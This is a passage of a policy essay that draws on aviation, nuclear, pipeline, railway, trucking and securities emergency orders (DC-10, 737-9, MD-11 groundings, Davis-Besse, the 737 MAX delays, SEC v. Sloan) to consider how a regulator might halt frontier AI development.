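When the Board reconsidered its procedure, most of the nine public comments called the assumption unfair. The NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) summarizes several alternatives. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted judges to consider how long the FAA had known about the alleged conduct. The Transport Workers Union proposed making the FAA show a substantial likelihood of winning, as someone seeking an urgent injunction in court must. A trade association for air charter and other aviation businesses suggested presuming the allegations true only until the holder produced evidence against them. The FAA was mainly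 concerned that holders might treat the petition as a full trial, and it asked the Board to limit their evidence to whether there was an emergency.

The Board kept the assumption but required judges to consider relevant evidence about the emergency. It had only four law judges, who travelled to hearings nationwide, and it said they could not hold a hearing and write a sound decision within five days. The judges also needed to see witnesses in person to judge their credibility.

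This explains why there is no hearing, but not why the judge must assume that every allegation is true. A judge can read sworn statements and training records in five days and decide whether the FAA has adequate evidence. The NRC's boards can do this on documents alone, though they took six weeks in Shea's case. Some disputes depend on whether a witness is honest, and in those the judge could give the FAA the benefit of the doubt until the hearing.

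The assumption would be a more serious problem in an AI case. A regulator might allege that a half-trained model could help someone build a biological weapon. Few judges would let training continue if they had to assume this was true, so a developer who disputed the tests would almost automatically lose. A better review would combine the NRC's evidence standard with aviation's deadlines and immediate stay. The reviewer would also need technical staff who did not work for the agency that issued the order. The FAA's several hundred emergency orders a year gave the Board's judges regular practice, but an AI reviewer might go years without a case.

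An emergency order can still come months after the problem it addresses began. On April 17, 2024, the FAA (2024) announced an emergency suspension of Sawyer Aviation, an Arizona charter company, alleging that it had lacked a required director of maintenance since October 21, 2023, and a required chief pilot since December 1. The announcement did not say when the FAA had learned of the vacancies, so the delay may have been the company's fault.

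### When the deadlines fail

On October 1, 2025, the federal government ran out of funding and the NTSB furloughed all its law judges. The NTSB's *Notice of Unavailability* (2025) postponed every hearing, including emergency ones, and stated that the judges could not issue decisions. Certificate holders could still file papers, but nobody would act on them until the office reopened.

The statute does not make an emergency order lapse when the Board misses a deadline, so the holder bears the losses from any delay, even one the government causes. Under the coal mining law in *Hodel*, the government bears the risk of delay because its order lapses without a timely hearing. A holder who wins may be able to recover legal fees from the FAA under the Equal Access to Justice Act, but the Act does not cover lost earnings.

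Small operators have borne most of this risk. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) counted 52 emergency revocations against air taxi and commuter operators between January 1987 and May 1991, five of which were later overturned or reduced. The FAA issued none against a major airline in that period. A frontier developer is more like a major airline than an air taxi firm, so this record shows little about how the procedure would work against a company of that size.

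## One operator or the whole industry: groundings and emergency orders in transport

When the FAA suspended New York Helicopter Charter, other sightseeing companies could keep flying. The FAA's evidence, a vacant post, concerned only that company. If investigators had found a crack in a part used on every helicopter of the same model, stopping only that company would have left other companies' passengers in danger.

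To issue an order against one operator, a regulator needs proof about that company, such as what it did or the condition of its equipment. For an industry-wide order, it needs proof that other companies share the fault. It has usually not inspected most of their equipment, so it must infer the danger from something they have in common. The NRC did this in 1979, when it shut five reactors because one engineering firm had checked the pipes at all of them. The inference is easier in aviation, where airlines fly hundreds of nearly identical aircraft.

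### Three grounded aircraft

The FAA can ground a type of aircraft by suspending the manufacturer's type certificate, which is the approval of the design. It can also issue an emergency airworthiness directive, which sets out what owners must do before an aircraft flies again.

| | DC-10 | Boeing 737-9 | MD-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | May 25, 1979 | January 5, 2024 | November 4, 2025 |
| Order | June 6, 1979 (12 days) | January 6, 2024 (1 day) | November 8, 2025 (4 days) |
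| Legal instrument | Emergency suspension of the type certificate | Emergency airworthiness directive | Emergency airworthiness directive |
| Aircraft | 138 at US airlines | 171, of which 144 were US-registered | 109 US-registered |
| Condition for return | FAA finds that the design meets its standards | Inspection and repair by an FAA-approved method | Inspection and repair by an FAA-approved method |
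| Path to return opened | July 13, 1979 (37 days) | January 24, 2024 (18 days) | May 2026 (about 6 months) |

An American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing while taking off from Chicago. The crash killed 273 people. The FAA first ordered airlines to inspect their pylons, a narrower remedy than grounding the fleet. By June 2, investigators had linked a pattern of cracks to a maintenance shortcut. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, recommended removing the engine before the pylon, but some maintenance crews used a forklift to take both off together. This suggested that the problem lay with certain operators rather than with every DC-10.

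*British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond*, a federal appeals court opinion (Robb, 1981), describes two discoveries that undermined the narrower approach. A United Airlines DC-10 had damage that the shortcut apparently had not caused. On the evening of June 5, the FAA confirmed that two American Airlines aircraft had cracks that the first inspections had missed. At 2:20 the next morning, FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond decided to suspend the type certificate.

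The order, which the NTSB (1979) reprinted in its accident report, named only McDonnell Douglas, but in practice it stopped 138 aircraft at eight US airlines, according to The Air Current. The FAA said it had reason to believe that the aircraft "may not" meet its standards, but did not say that the design was unsafe. McDonnell Douglas objected that the cracks had appeared only on the shorter-range model, but the engine-and-pylon assembly was almost identical on the others, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. Since inspections had already missed some cracks, the FAA had good reason to include all the models.

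The FAA treated other manufacturers' aircraft less strictly. It ordered pylon inspections on Boeing 747s, Lockheed L-1011s and Airbus A300s. *Widebodies Passing Inspections* (1979), an FAA newsletter item, reported that airlines had finished more than 70% of these inspections by June 27.

William Fowler, the NTSB judge who later denied the first petitions under the Hoover Bill, reviewed the suspension. *Blow to DC10 hopes* (Bloxham, 1979) reports that in July he ruled he would lift it within 48 hours unless the FAA appealed. The FAA's lawyer said the agency would appeal, and that a separate order banning DC-10s from taking off or landing in the United States would keep them grounded anyway. A stay of one order therefore does little for a company when a second order based on the same facts remains in force.

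The FAA ended the suspension on July 13, after finding that the DC-10 met its standards in the matters investigated. That day it also required more pylon inspections and a modified stall-warning system before any of the aircraft flew, and banned airlines from installing the engine and pylon as a unit. The FAA's doubt about the design's compliance had proved largely unfounded, but the grounding had exposed problems that needed fixing. The NTSB later concluded that improper maintenance had led to the crash and that the design's vulnerability to maintenance damage had contributed.

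The separate order also covered foreign-registered DC-10s. European regulators devised their own inspection programme, and Britain cleared its aircraft on June 19, but the FAA kept them out of US airspace until July 13. Two years later, Robb's court held that this had violated the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The treaty required the United States to accept other countries' airworthiness certificates unless their requirements fell below the international minimum, and Bond had never claimed that they did.

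**The 737-9.** In 2024 the FAA used a directive to ground 737-9s after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines flight over Oregon. The pilots landed safely. The 737-9 belongs to the 737 MAX family, which the FAA had grounded in 2019 over a different fault. The 2024 order covered only aircraft with a plug, which were 171 of the 215 737-9s in the world, according to FlightGlobal.

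The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) rests on the finding that the unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop" in other aircraft of the same design. The FAA did not have to show that anyone had broken a rule. A directive is legally a rule, so the agency also had to find good cause for skipping the usual public comment period. Owners received no hearing after the order, but they could send comments for 45 days after publication, propose another way to comply, or challenge the directive in a federal appeals court.

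The FAA did not extend its grounding order to an older model, the 737-900ER, even though its door plug was identical. ch-aviation reported that the agency only encouraged operators to check it, after some had found problems with bolts. The older model's years of service may explain the difference.

The FAA expected each inspection to take four to eight hours and cost up to $680. It put the total for US operators at $12,240, which is enough for only 18 of the 144 aircraft the directive covered. The correct total, about $98,000, would still have left out the much larger cost of keeping the aircraft on the ground. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) shows why the grounding lasted so long. The agency approved an inspection method on January 8, but by the next day Boeing was revising its instructions. The FAA then asked for data from 40 trial inspections and approved the final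 method on January 24. Fortune (2024) reported that airlines cancelled hundreds of flights and that United expected to lose money that quarter because of the grounding.

**The MD-11.** A UPS freighter crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, after its left engine and pylon came off during takeoff, killing 15 people. The MD-11 is a successor to the DC-10 and has a similar pylon. The FAA issued its order on MD-11s before it knew why the pylon had failed. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) states that the agency had no definitive data for estimating the cost of inspections and repairs. The FAA soon extended the order to DC-10s. According to Flightradar24, this covered eight more aircraft in recent use, including some belonging to 10 Tanker, which drops fire retardant on wildfires.

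UPS and FedEx had stopped flying their MD-11s the day before the order, on Boeing's advice, according to FreightWaves' *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection*. Alaska and United had also grounded 737-9s before the FAA acted. For these companies, the main effect of the orders was that they could no longer decide for themselves when it was safe to resume flying.

The later investigation showed how hard it can be to separate an operator's fault from a product's. Funk (2026) reported in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* that Boeing had recommended closer checks of the pylon bearings years earlier, but UPS had never required them. UPS replied that Boeing had wrongly said a bearing failure would not threaten safe flight, and Boeing acknowledged misjudging the risk. A single-operator order would have required the FAA to blame UPS within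 days, and would have let other companies keep flying aircraft with the same kind of bearing.

The FAA approved Boeing's repair procedure in May 2026. Airlines had to replace the bearing before flying their MD-11s again, and FedEx resumed MD-11 flights on May 10. Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reports that FedEx planned to remove pylons from aircraft parked around the world and ship them to its maintenance centres. AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* (2026) put the possible cost of the grounding to FedEx at up to $175 million. UPS had retired its MD-11s in January. FedEx intends to fly its own until 2032, and in December 2026 it ordered 16 Boeing cargo jets to prepare for their retirement (BNN Bloomberg, *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement*, 2026).

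None of the three orders had a time limit. In 2024 and 2025, the FAA also made return to service depend on an inspection method that did not yet exist. Engineers could develop one because they knew what a sound bolt or bearing looked like. There may be no such standard for an AI model, or for operators like those at Peach Bottom.

### Pipelines: one operator at a time, until 2016

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates oil and gas pipelines. Under section 60112 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, it can issue a corrective action order to the operator of a hazardous pipeline. The order can require testing, repairs, lower pressure or a shutdown. The agency normally has to offer a hearing first, but it can skip the hearing if delay would probably lead to serious harm. The operator then gets a hearing "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline.

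This works well after a leak, when everyone knows which pipeline is dangerous. It works badly if a steel mill has sold defective pipe to thirty companies. PHMSA would have to identify each company, make findings about each pipeline and write thirty orders. It could warn the whole industry in an advisory bulletin, but companies were free to ignore the warning, and a new regulation could take years. Railway and aviation regulators could already act immediately against a danger shared by many companies.

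Congress filled this gap in the PIPES Act of 2016, which added the power to issue emergency orders to section 60117. An order can bind many owners and operators without prior notice or a hearing, but only as far as necessary to remove an "imminent hazard". The statute defines such a hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of causing death or other serious harm before a formal proceeding could be completed. If that proceeding would take six months, a danger likely to cause serious harm in the fourth month is imminent.

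The new power came with duties that the corrective action order lacks. Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Transportation must consider, as appropriate, its effect on:

- public health and safety;
- the national or regional economy, or national security;
- the ability of pipeline companies to keep supplying their customers.

The Secretary must also consult federal agencies, state agencies and people who know how pipelines operate, but can choose which ones. The written order must explain how the Secretary took these effects into account and why PHMSA's narrower powers would not be enough. These duties make sense for gas because if one company shuts down a pipeline, others may be able to supply its customers, but if every company with the same type of pipe shuts it down at once in January, homes may have no heat. The statute does not set a minimum time for consultation, so in an emergency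 the Secretary could consult people in a few phone calls.

A company can petition for review. The order lapses if the agency has not decided the petition within 30 days, unless the Secretary states in writing by then that the imminent hazard still exists. If a company petitioned on March 1 and officials did nothing, the order would lapse after March 30.

This is weaker than a real duration cap, because the 30 days do not begin until someone petitions and the Secretary can keep the order in effect without first holding a hearing. The written statement does help the company by allowing it to sue in federal district court, which must expedite the case. The order remains in force during the lawsuit unless the Secretary suspends it.

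### Railways and trucks

The rule on undecided petitions closely follows an older railway law, section 20104 of Title 49. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) can use that law against one railway or all of them. On July 6, 2013, an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and exploded, killing 47 people. On August 2, the FRA issued Emergency Order 28 to every railway on the national network. It could do so without finding that any US railway had broken a rule, and it acted before Canadian investigators had finished their work.

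Under the order, railways could still carry oil, but they could not leave trains with specified amounts of dangerous cargo unattended on main lines outside yards unless they had a plan justifying the location and circumstances. Crews had to lock the locomotive or disable its controls, and tell a dispatcher how many hand brakes they had set. Railways had 30 days to put these measures in place. The FRA turned much of the order into a permanent rule in 2015.

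Emergency Order 28 would have done little damage if the FRA had been wrong about the danger. Railways would have spent money on locks, paperwork and people to watch trains, but freight would still have moved. An industry-wide AI order could likewise prohibit one practice, such as training a model with live internet access, and let the rest of the work continue.

Unusually, the railway law also lets a railway worker sue to compel an emergency order if the Secretary has failed, without any reasonable basis, to issue one and the worker may face imminent injury as a result.

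Emergency orders for trucks and buses usually target a single company. Under section 521 of Title 49, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration can order a vehicle or driver off the road, or shut down all or part of a company. It must first find that a violation poses an imminent hazard, meaning a condition that substantially increases the likelihood of serious injury or death if it is not stopped immediately. The restrictions can go no further than the hazard requires, and the company is entitled to a review within ten days.

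A small bus company can get around such an order by reopening under another name. In May 2012 the agency shut down 26 bus operations, mostly on routes between New York and Florida. Thirteen of them were still running despite earlier orders to stop. A frontier developer could not reopen under another name so easily, but a single-operator order would still need to cover any checkpoint the developer moved to a subsidiary or partner.

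### What the choice does to competitors

If a regulator stops one bus company, its passengers will probably book with a rival. That is fair if the company neglected safety, but if the regulator was wrong, the company may win its review and still not recover its customers. A frontier developer that expects to be stopped while its rivals keep training has a strong reason to withhold bad test results.

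An industry-wide order reduces this problem only partly, because it applies equally to every user of one product, but their competitors may use a different one. Alaska and United were the only US airlines with 737-9s, so the 2024 grounding gave every other US airline an advantage.

It also multiplies the cost of a mistake. Suppose a month's halt would cost each of five developers $300 million. If the regulator has misread a test result, a single-operator order wastes $300 million, while an order against all five wastes $1.5 billion and leaves nobody to take over the work.

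The regulator should therefore ask how likely each additional company is to share the fault. In the MD-11 case, the FAA could judge this from the design, because the aircraft had the same pylon. AI developers share no type certificate and train different models on different data, so a dangerous result in one model is only weak evidence about another. The case for an industry-wide order would be much stronger if several companies used the same faulty training method or security software, or if tests found the same behaviour in models from more than one company.

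Even an order against every US developer would leave foreign developers free to continue. The FAA at least had some practical control over foreign airlines, because their DC-10s had to land at American airports, but a court still held that the agency had gone too far. A company training a model abroad may not need anything from the United States that an order could withhold.

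## Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX: regulators who had the power and waited

The NRC and the FAA have also held back when they had the power to stop something dangerous. In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, but the agency never issued it. In late 2018, the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a fatal crash, and a second crash followed. Later inquiries into both decisions recorded much of what officials knew and why they waited.

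### The order the NRC put aside

The top of Davis-Besse's reactor vessel was a steel cap six inches thick, with metal tubes called nozzles passing through it. In the spring of 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack could grow until the nozzle snapped off, letting the pressurized water that cooled the reactor escape through the hole.

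In August, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant stopped for refuelling on March 31, 2002.

According to a 2004 GAO report, NRC staff knew that autumn that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and that three had the more dangerous kind of crack. They also knew that FirstEnergy had not recently examined all its nozzles and that one of its managers agreed leaks were likely. The plant's operating rules prohibited any leak from this part of the reactor. In September, the staff concluded that the plant met only one of the five safety principles they were using.

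The draft order went to the commissioners on November 21. About a week later, the NRC told FirstEnergy about it and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and shut down by February 16. The NRC accepted the offer within days.

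One NRC official later called the measures "window dressing". Staff did value the assigned operator, but learned after agreeing to the delay that the operator would also have other duties.

Davis-Besse shut down on February 16, and in early March workers found a cavity beside one of the cracked nozzles. The cooling water contained boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, and leaking acid had eaten away the steel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the hole was about 4 by 5 inches across and 6 inches deep. Only a stainless steel lining about three-sixteenths of an inch thick remained. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way and the backup safety systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

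The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. In 2004, the NRC estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the cap failed. Repairs, other work and replacement electricity cost FirstEnergy about $640 million before the plant restarted in March 2004.

The delay exposed the public to seven more weeks of a danger that nobody at the NRC had recognized, but it did not cause the cavity. The NRC (2004) pointed out to the GAO that workers would have found the same corrosion if the plant had shut on December 31.

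### One chance in 200,000

NRC staff had tried to calculate the risk of waiting. They estimated a 1-in-50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and let cooling water escape. FirstEnergy supplied a 1-in-370 chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core. Multiplying the two gives a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. The staff put the risk for the seven weeks at 1 in 200,000, although that annual rate gives a figure closer to 1 in 140,000.

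The GAO and the NRC disagreed about whether this was acceptable. The GAO compared the yearly figure with NRC guidance on licence changes, under which the agency would generally reject an added risk above 1 in 100,000 per year. The NRC replied that nobody had proposed running the plant for a year, and that the risk over the weeks in question was within the guidance. That is a fair objection to the GAO's comparison. But the GAO also cited guidance on relaxing a plant's operating rules, which suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million, and the seven-week figure was ten times that limit.

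The estimate was also highly uncertain. An NRC staff assessment of November 30, quoted by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, gave a range from about 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 7,700 per year. The calculation left out corrosion. NRC staff believed that FirstEnergy had tried to clean old acid deposits off the cap, and small leaks onto a clean cap leave harmless dry crystals. The GAO's consultants thought the staff should have anticipated corrosion anyway, since French plants had already reported it.

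### The Inspector General, the commissioners and the GAO

The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported in December 2002 that the agency had delayed "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy expense. He also found that the agency seemed to want "absolute proof" of a safety problem before shutting down a plant.

Nine days later the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), rejected most of this on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He wrote that the agency's experts had unanimously found no significant safety concern about running the plant until February 16, and that the nozzle cracks had turned out to be within the range they predicted. He said the August request had always allowed a plant to justify a later date, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy could not. He called blaming the staff for corrosion they did not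 know about "Monday-morning quarterbacking". But he conceded that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's measures.

The commissioners were right that the cavity does not prove the decision wrong. But what the staff knew at the time supported the order. They knew that the plant was probably leaking, in breach of its operating rules, and that their risk estimate was very uncertain.

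The GAO could not determine whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision and did not explain it in writing for a year. The GAO also found no evidence in the files to confirm or refute the Inspector General's claim about FirstEnergy's costs. It found that the NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. Staff had taken their five principles from guidance on licence amendments, which did not say how to weigh them or what to do if a plant failed some of them.

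The GAO recommended writing such guidance. The NRC refused, saying that its rules were sufficient in the "vast majority of situations" and that senior managers should decide the unusual ones. Davis-Besse was an unusual situation, so the NRC did not answer the GAO's criticism.

### The 737 MAX between two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond if the plane's controls behaved this way. It also decided that Boeing would have to change the software.

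On December 3, FAA staff estimated that without a software fix, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. The estimate assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and took the emergency directive into account. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority published in 2020, describes the analysis.

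The fifteen projected crashes were a total for the fleet's lifetime, and the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. If the crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each, the few hundred MAXs then in service would have had roughly a 2% chance of another crash before July. That is a high risk for an accident that could kill everyone on board, but it is a much less obvious reason to ground the aircraft than fifteen crashes.

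The estimate also assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS misfired. If one in ten failed to, the chance of a crash before July would be nearer 20%. Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption, because in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, while FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four. The pilot described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it had told the FAA.

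In February 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". He later told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the December analysis. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes.

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff. It was the second MAX crash, and the two killed 346 people. Regulators in other countries began grounding the aircraft. Some FAA engineers urged their agency to do the same, but senior officials overruled them, according to AP's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). On March 12, an FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at over 13 times the agency's guideline, Shepardson reported for Reuters. According to AP, the chance of another accident within 60 days was about 25%.

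The FAA said it waited because it wanted better data. The Transportation Department's Inspector General examined officials' emails and confirmed this in a 2023 report that AVweb quotes. The FAA had received preliminary flight data on March 11, but they were not detailed enough to compare with the Lion Air crash. Officials were frustrated that other countries had acted before anyone had data linking the two accidents, according to Sawt Beirut's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*.

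The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after every other aviation authority had done so, according to FLYING's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says*. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

No MAX crashed during the three days after the second accident, so the delay between October and March was more serious. By December, the FAA knew that MCAS had helped cause the Lion Air crash and that the software needed changing. Grounding the fleet until Boeing changed the software would have prevented the second accident.

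The House majority blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Committee Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the crash estimate came from the FAA's own documents. The Inspector General's 2023 findings were milder. HSToday reported that the FAA had broadly followed its usual process for assessing risk after an accident, and that this process left much to engineers' judgment. The FAA had not updated the guidance for it in more than ten years and lacked data on how pilots react in abnormal situations.

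### Why they waited

An unclear threshold contributed to both delays. The NRC had no test for deciding when to shut down a plant, and its staff struggled to explain why December 31 was safer than January 1. A company can raise this objection to any deadline and use it to win one short extension after another. The FAA had a numerical guideline, but it had no rule for what managers should do when a draft analysis showed a risk 13 times higher than the guideline and they did not yet trust the data.

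Both agencies also relied on information from the companies they regulated. FirstEnergy recorded that workers had cleaned the reactor cap in 2000, but they had not finished the job. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to an earlier Inspector General report that HSToday summarized. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the FAA later tested the repaired aircraft.

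The regulators shared the blame with the companies. FirstEnergy had to clean acid from Davis-Besse's air coolers 28 times in less than three years. NRC inspectors knew about the acid and rust at the plant but did not recognize what they meant, and the agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer. A regulator of frontier AI would face a similar problem, because the developer would hold the model and most of the test results. Access to this evidence would help only if the regulator's staff could interpret it.

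Stopping has an immediate and visible cost, while the harm it prevents may never happen. In 2000, replacement electricity during a routine shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $550,000 a day. The NRC estimated a 1-in-200,000 chance that the seven-week delay would lead to a meltdown. If a meltdown would do $100 billion of damage, the expected damage from the delay was $500,000, less than the company's cost for one day of shutdown. An official who weighed those numbers honestly would have chosen to wait, and the error would have been in trusting the estimate. Whether anyone at the NRC reasoned this way is still disputed, and the FAA said it delayed because it needed data.

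There is less evidence that either agency feared losing in court. The head of the NRC's reactor office told the Inspector General that he lacked a regulatory basis for the order and so had never intended to issue it. But the agency's lawyers had approved the draft, and Meserve wrote that no senior colleague remembered the official raising this doubt.

The official may have been thinking of an order based on a proven leak. The GAO called this a "Catch-22", since the NRC could not prove a leak without shutting the reactor to look. The draft order avoided this problem by citing a potentially hazardous condition instead, and the NRC's rule on immediately effective orders requires only adequate evidence. Leaks at all six similar reactors probably met that standard. The NRC may also have been out of practice. The GAO counted only one enforcement order shutting an operating plant, Peach Bottom,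 in the NRC's first 28 years. That count seems to omit the five reactors the NRC shut in 1979.

### Whether the proposed remedies work

Written triggers have the best record of the proposed remedies, at least for conditions that a plant can measure. Davis-Besse's operating rules required a shutdown within 36 hours if anyone found a leak in the reactor's pressure boundary, and the NRC told the GAO that plants had shut down many times under similar rules. In France, regulators required extensive nozzle inspections, and more frequent ones if cracks appeared. Operators found it cheaper to replace the caps, so regulators did not need to order shutdowns.

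But a trigger can also give false reassurance. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unknown sources. Davis-Besse's leakage had risen to several times its historical level but stayed below the limit, so inspectors did not pursue it. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit. An AI regulator that set a threshold on a dangerous-capability test might likewise overlook a model that scored just below it, even if the score was rising quickly. The regulator would therefore need a second trigger for unexplained change.

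Requiring the agency to record why it issued no order would make its decisions easier to review, but there is little sign that it would change them. The NRC's guidance already required staff to document important decisions, but they did not do it. After the Inspector General's report, Meserve told the agency's top manager to make sure this did not happen again. The FAA had a written estimate of the danger three months before the second crash, but the MAX kept flying. A useful requirement would set a deadline of days rather than months and make the official with the power to issue the order sign the explanation.

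Davis-Besse does not test outside referral, in which a second body reviews a decision not to act. Public interest groups asked for an independent review of the damaged reactor, but the NRC refused because the review would duplicate its own work, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Damage* (2002). The MAX offers some indirect evidence. Foreign regulators could ground the aircraft in their own airspace without the FAA's permission, and they did so before the FAA acted. They had less information than the FAA and might have been wrong, and none of them had grounded the MAX after the first crash. Still, their actions show that a second body can act faster if it has its own power to stop the activity. A reviewer that could only advise the FAA would have been in much the same position as the FAA engineers who were overruled by their managers.

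Congress reformed aircraft certification after the MAX crashes, but the changes came slowly. A required policy on appeals against certification decisions was due within 60 days of the law but took effect about two years late, in January 2023, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) still found the agency's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective. The FAA did ground the 737-9 within a day of the door-plug accident in January 2024. It may have learned from its delay in 2019, but a missing panel was much clearer evidence than the raw flight data from Ethiopia.

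## Stock trading suspensions: the ten-day limit and SEC v. Sloan

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, can stop trading in a company's shares on much less evidence than the NRC or the FAA needs for its orders. Congress balanced this power by limiting a suspension to at most ten business days. For decades the SEC got around the limit by issuing a new order whenever the old one expired, until a shareholder sued.

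Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC suspend trading in a security if "in its opinion the public interest and the protection of investors so require". The agency does not have to find a violation or an emergency, warn the company, or hear its side. Brokers and dealers may not trade the stock while the order lasts, so shareholders cannot sell.

Court review is narrow. Judges consider only the information that the SEC had when it acted. They cannot grant a stay unless a panel holds a hearing and finds that the SEC acted arbitrarily, abused its discretion or broke the law. Few companies could win a stay within ten business days, so the time limit is their main protection.

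### Thirty-seven orders in a row

Canadian Javelin was a Canadian company whose shares also traded in the United States. In November 1973, the SEC suspended trading in them over press releases it considered misleading, and it kept renewing the suspension until January 1975. Three months later, it learned that Canadian police were investigating suspected manipulation of the share price, and it suspended trading again, this time for 370 days through 37 consecutive orders.

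Samuel Sloan, a New York stockbroker, had bet against the company by selling borrowed shares, which he would later have to replace. The New Republic reported that he owed 33,400 shares when the first series of orders began. He also owned 13 shares. The SEC had been pursuing him for years over his firm's finances and record-keeping, and it revoked his registration as a broker the day before the second series began. Sloan, who was not a lawyer, argued his own case.

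Sloan struggled to get a ruling before the orders ended. A federal appeals court dismissed his earlier challenge in October 1975 because the SEC had offered him a hearing. The SEC rejected his first request for that hearing as improperly drafted and refused the next one in April 1976. Sloan sued again two days later. Nine days after he sued, the SEC let trading resume and then argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

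The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed in *Sloan v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1976). It held that Sloan's 13 shares were enough to let him sue, since the orders had prevented him from selling them. The judges upheld the first ten-day order, finding sufficient evidence of probable manipulation, but told the SEC to stop issuing such orders one after another.

The SEC took the case to the Supreme Court, where its general counsel, Harvey Pitt, defended the practice. According to the transcript of the first day (U.S. Supreme Court, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Samuel H. Sloan*, 1978), he said that the SEC had issued consecutive orders for 33 years and did so for about 20 stocks a year. When a Justice asked about 36 suspensions in a row, Pitt conceded that they might be an abuse of discretion, but he would not accept any fixed limit. He also declined to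 say how long the SEC should need to gather enough evidence to go to court.

The next day, Sloan told the Justices that there had actually been 37 orders, because the SEC's list had left out the one dated December 25, 1975. According to that day's Supreme Court transcript, a Justice asked whether all the commissioners had been in their offices on Christmas. Pitt said yes, then explained that they had probably voted three or four days earlier. His answer weakened his claim that the SEC reviewed the facts afresh for each order.

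The Court in Sloan also pointed out that another part of the Act let the SEC suspend trading in a stock for up to twelve months, after notice and a hearing. The SEC was therefore claiming that it could suspend trading for longer without a hearing than with one.

### What the Supreme Court decided

In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), all nine U.S. Supreme Court Justices ruled for Sloan. They first had to decide whether the case was moot, meaning the dispute was already over. Courts make an exception when the government's action is too short to litigate while it lasts and the same person can reasonably expect to face it again. Two consecutive suspensions might last only 20 days, too short for effective review. The Court also thought another series of suspensions was likely, because Canadian Javelin had "a history of sailing close to the wind" and Sloan still appeared to own its shares.

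The exception would matter for short AI halt orders because they would usually expire before a court could rule. A developer with one disputed order and a clean record might find it harder than Sloan did to show that another order was likely.

On the main question, the SEC argued that the ten-day limit applied to each order separately. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six Justices, held that ten days was the maximum for "any single set of circumstances". He wrote that suspending trading without notice or a hearing was "an awesome power" even for ten days, and that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to let the SEC extend that power almost without limit.

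The rest of the Act supported this reading. Where Congress allowed longer restrictions, such as a twelve-month suspension of a stock's registration, it required notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Rehnquist concluded that Congress meant the ten days to give the SEC time to prepare one of these slower remedies or go to court for an injunction.

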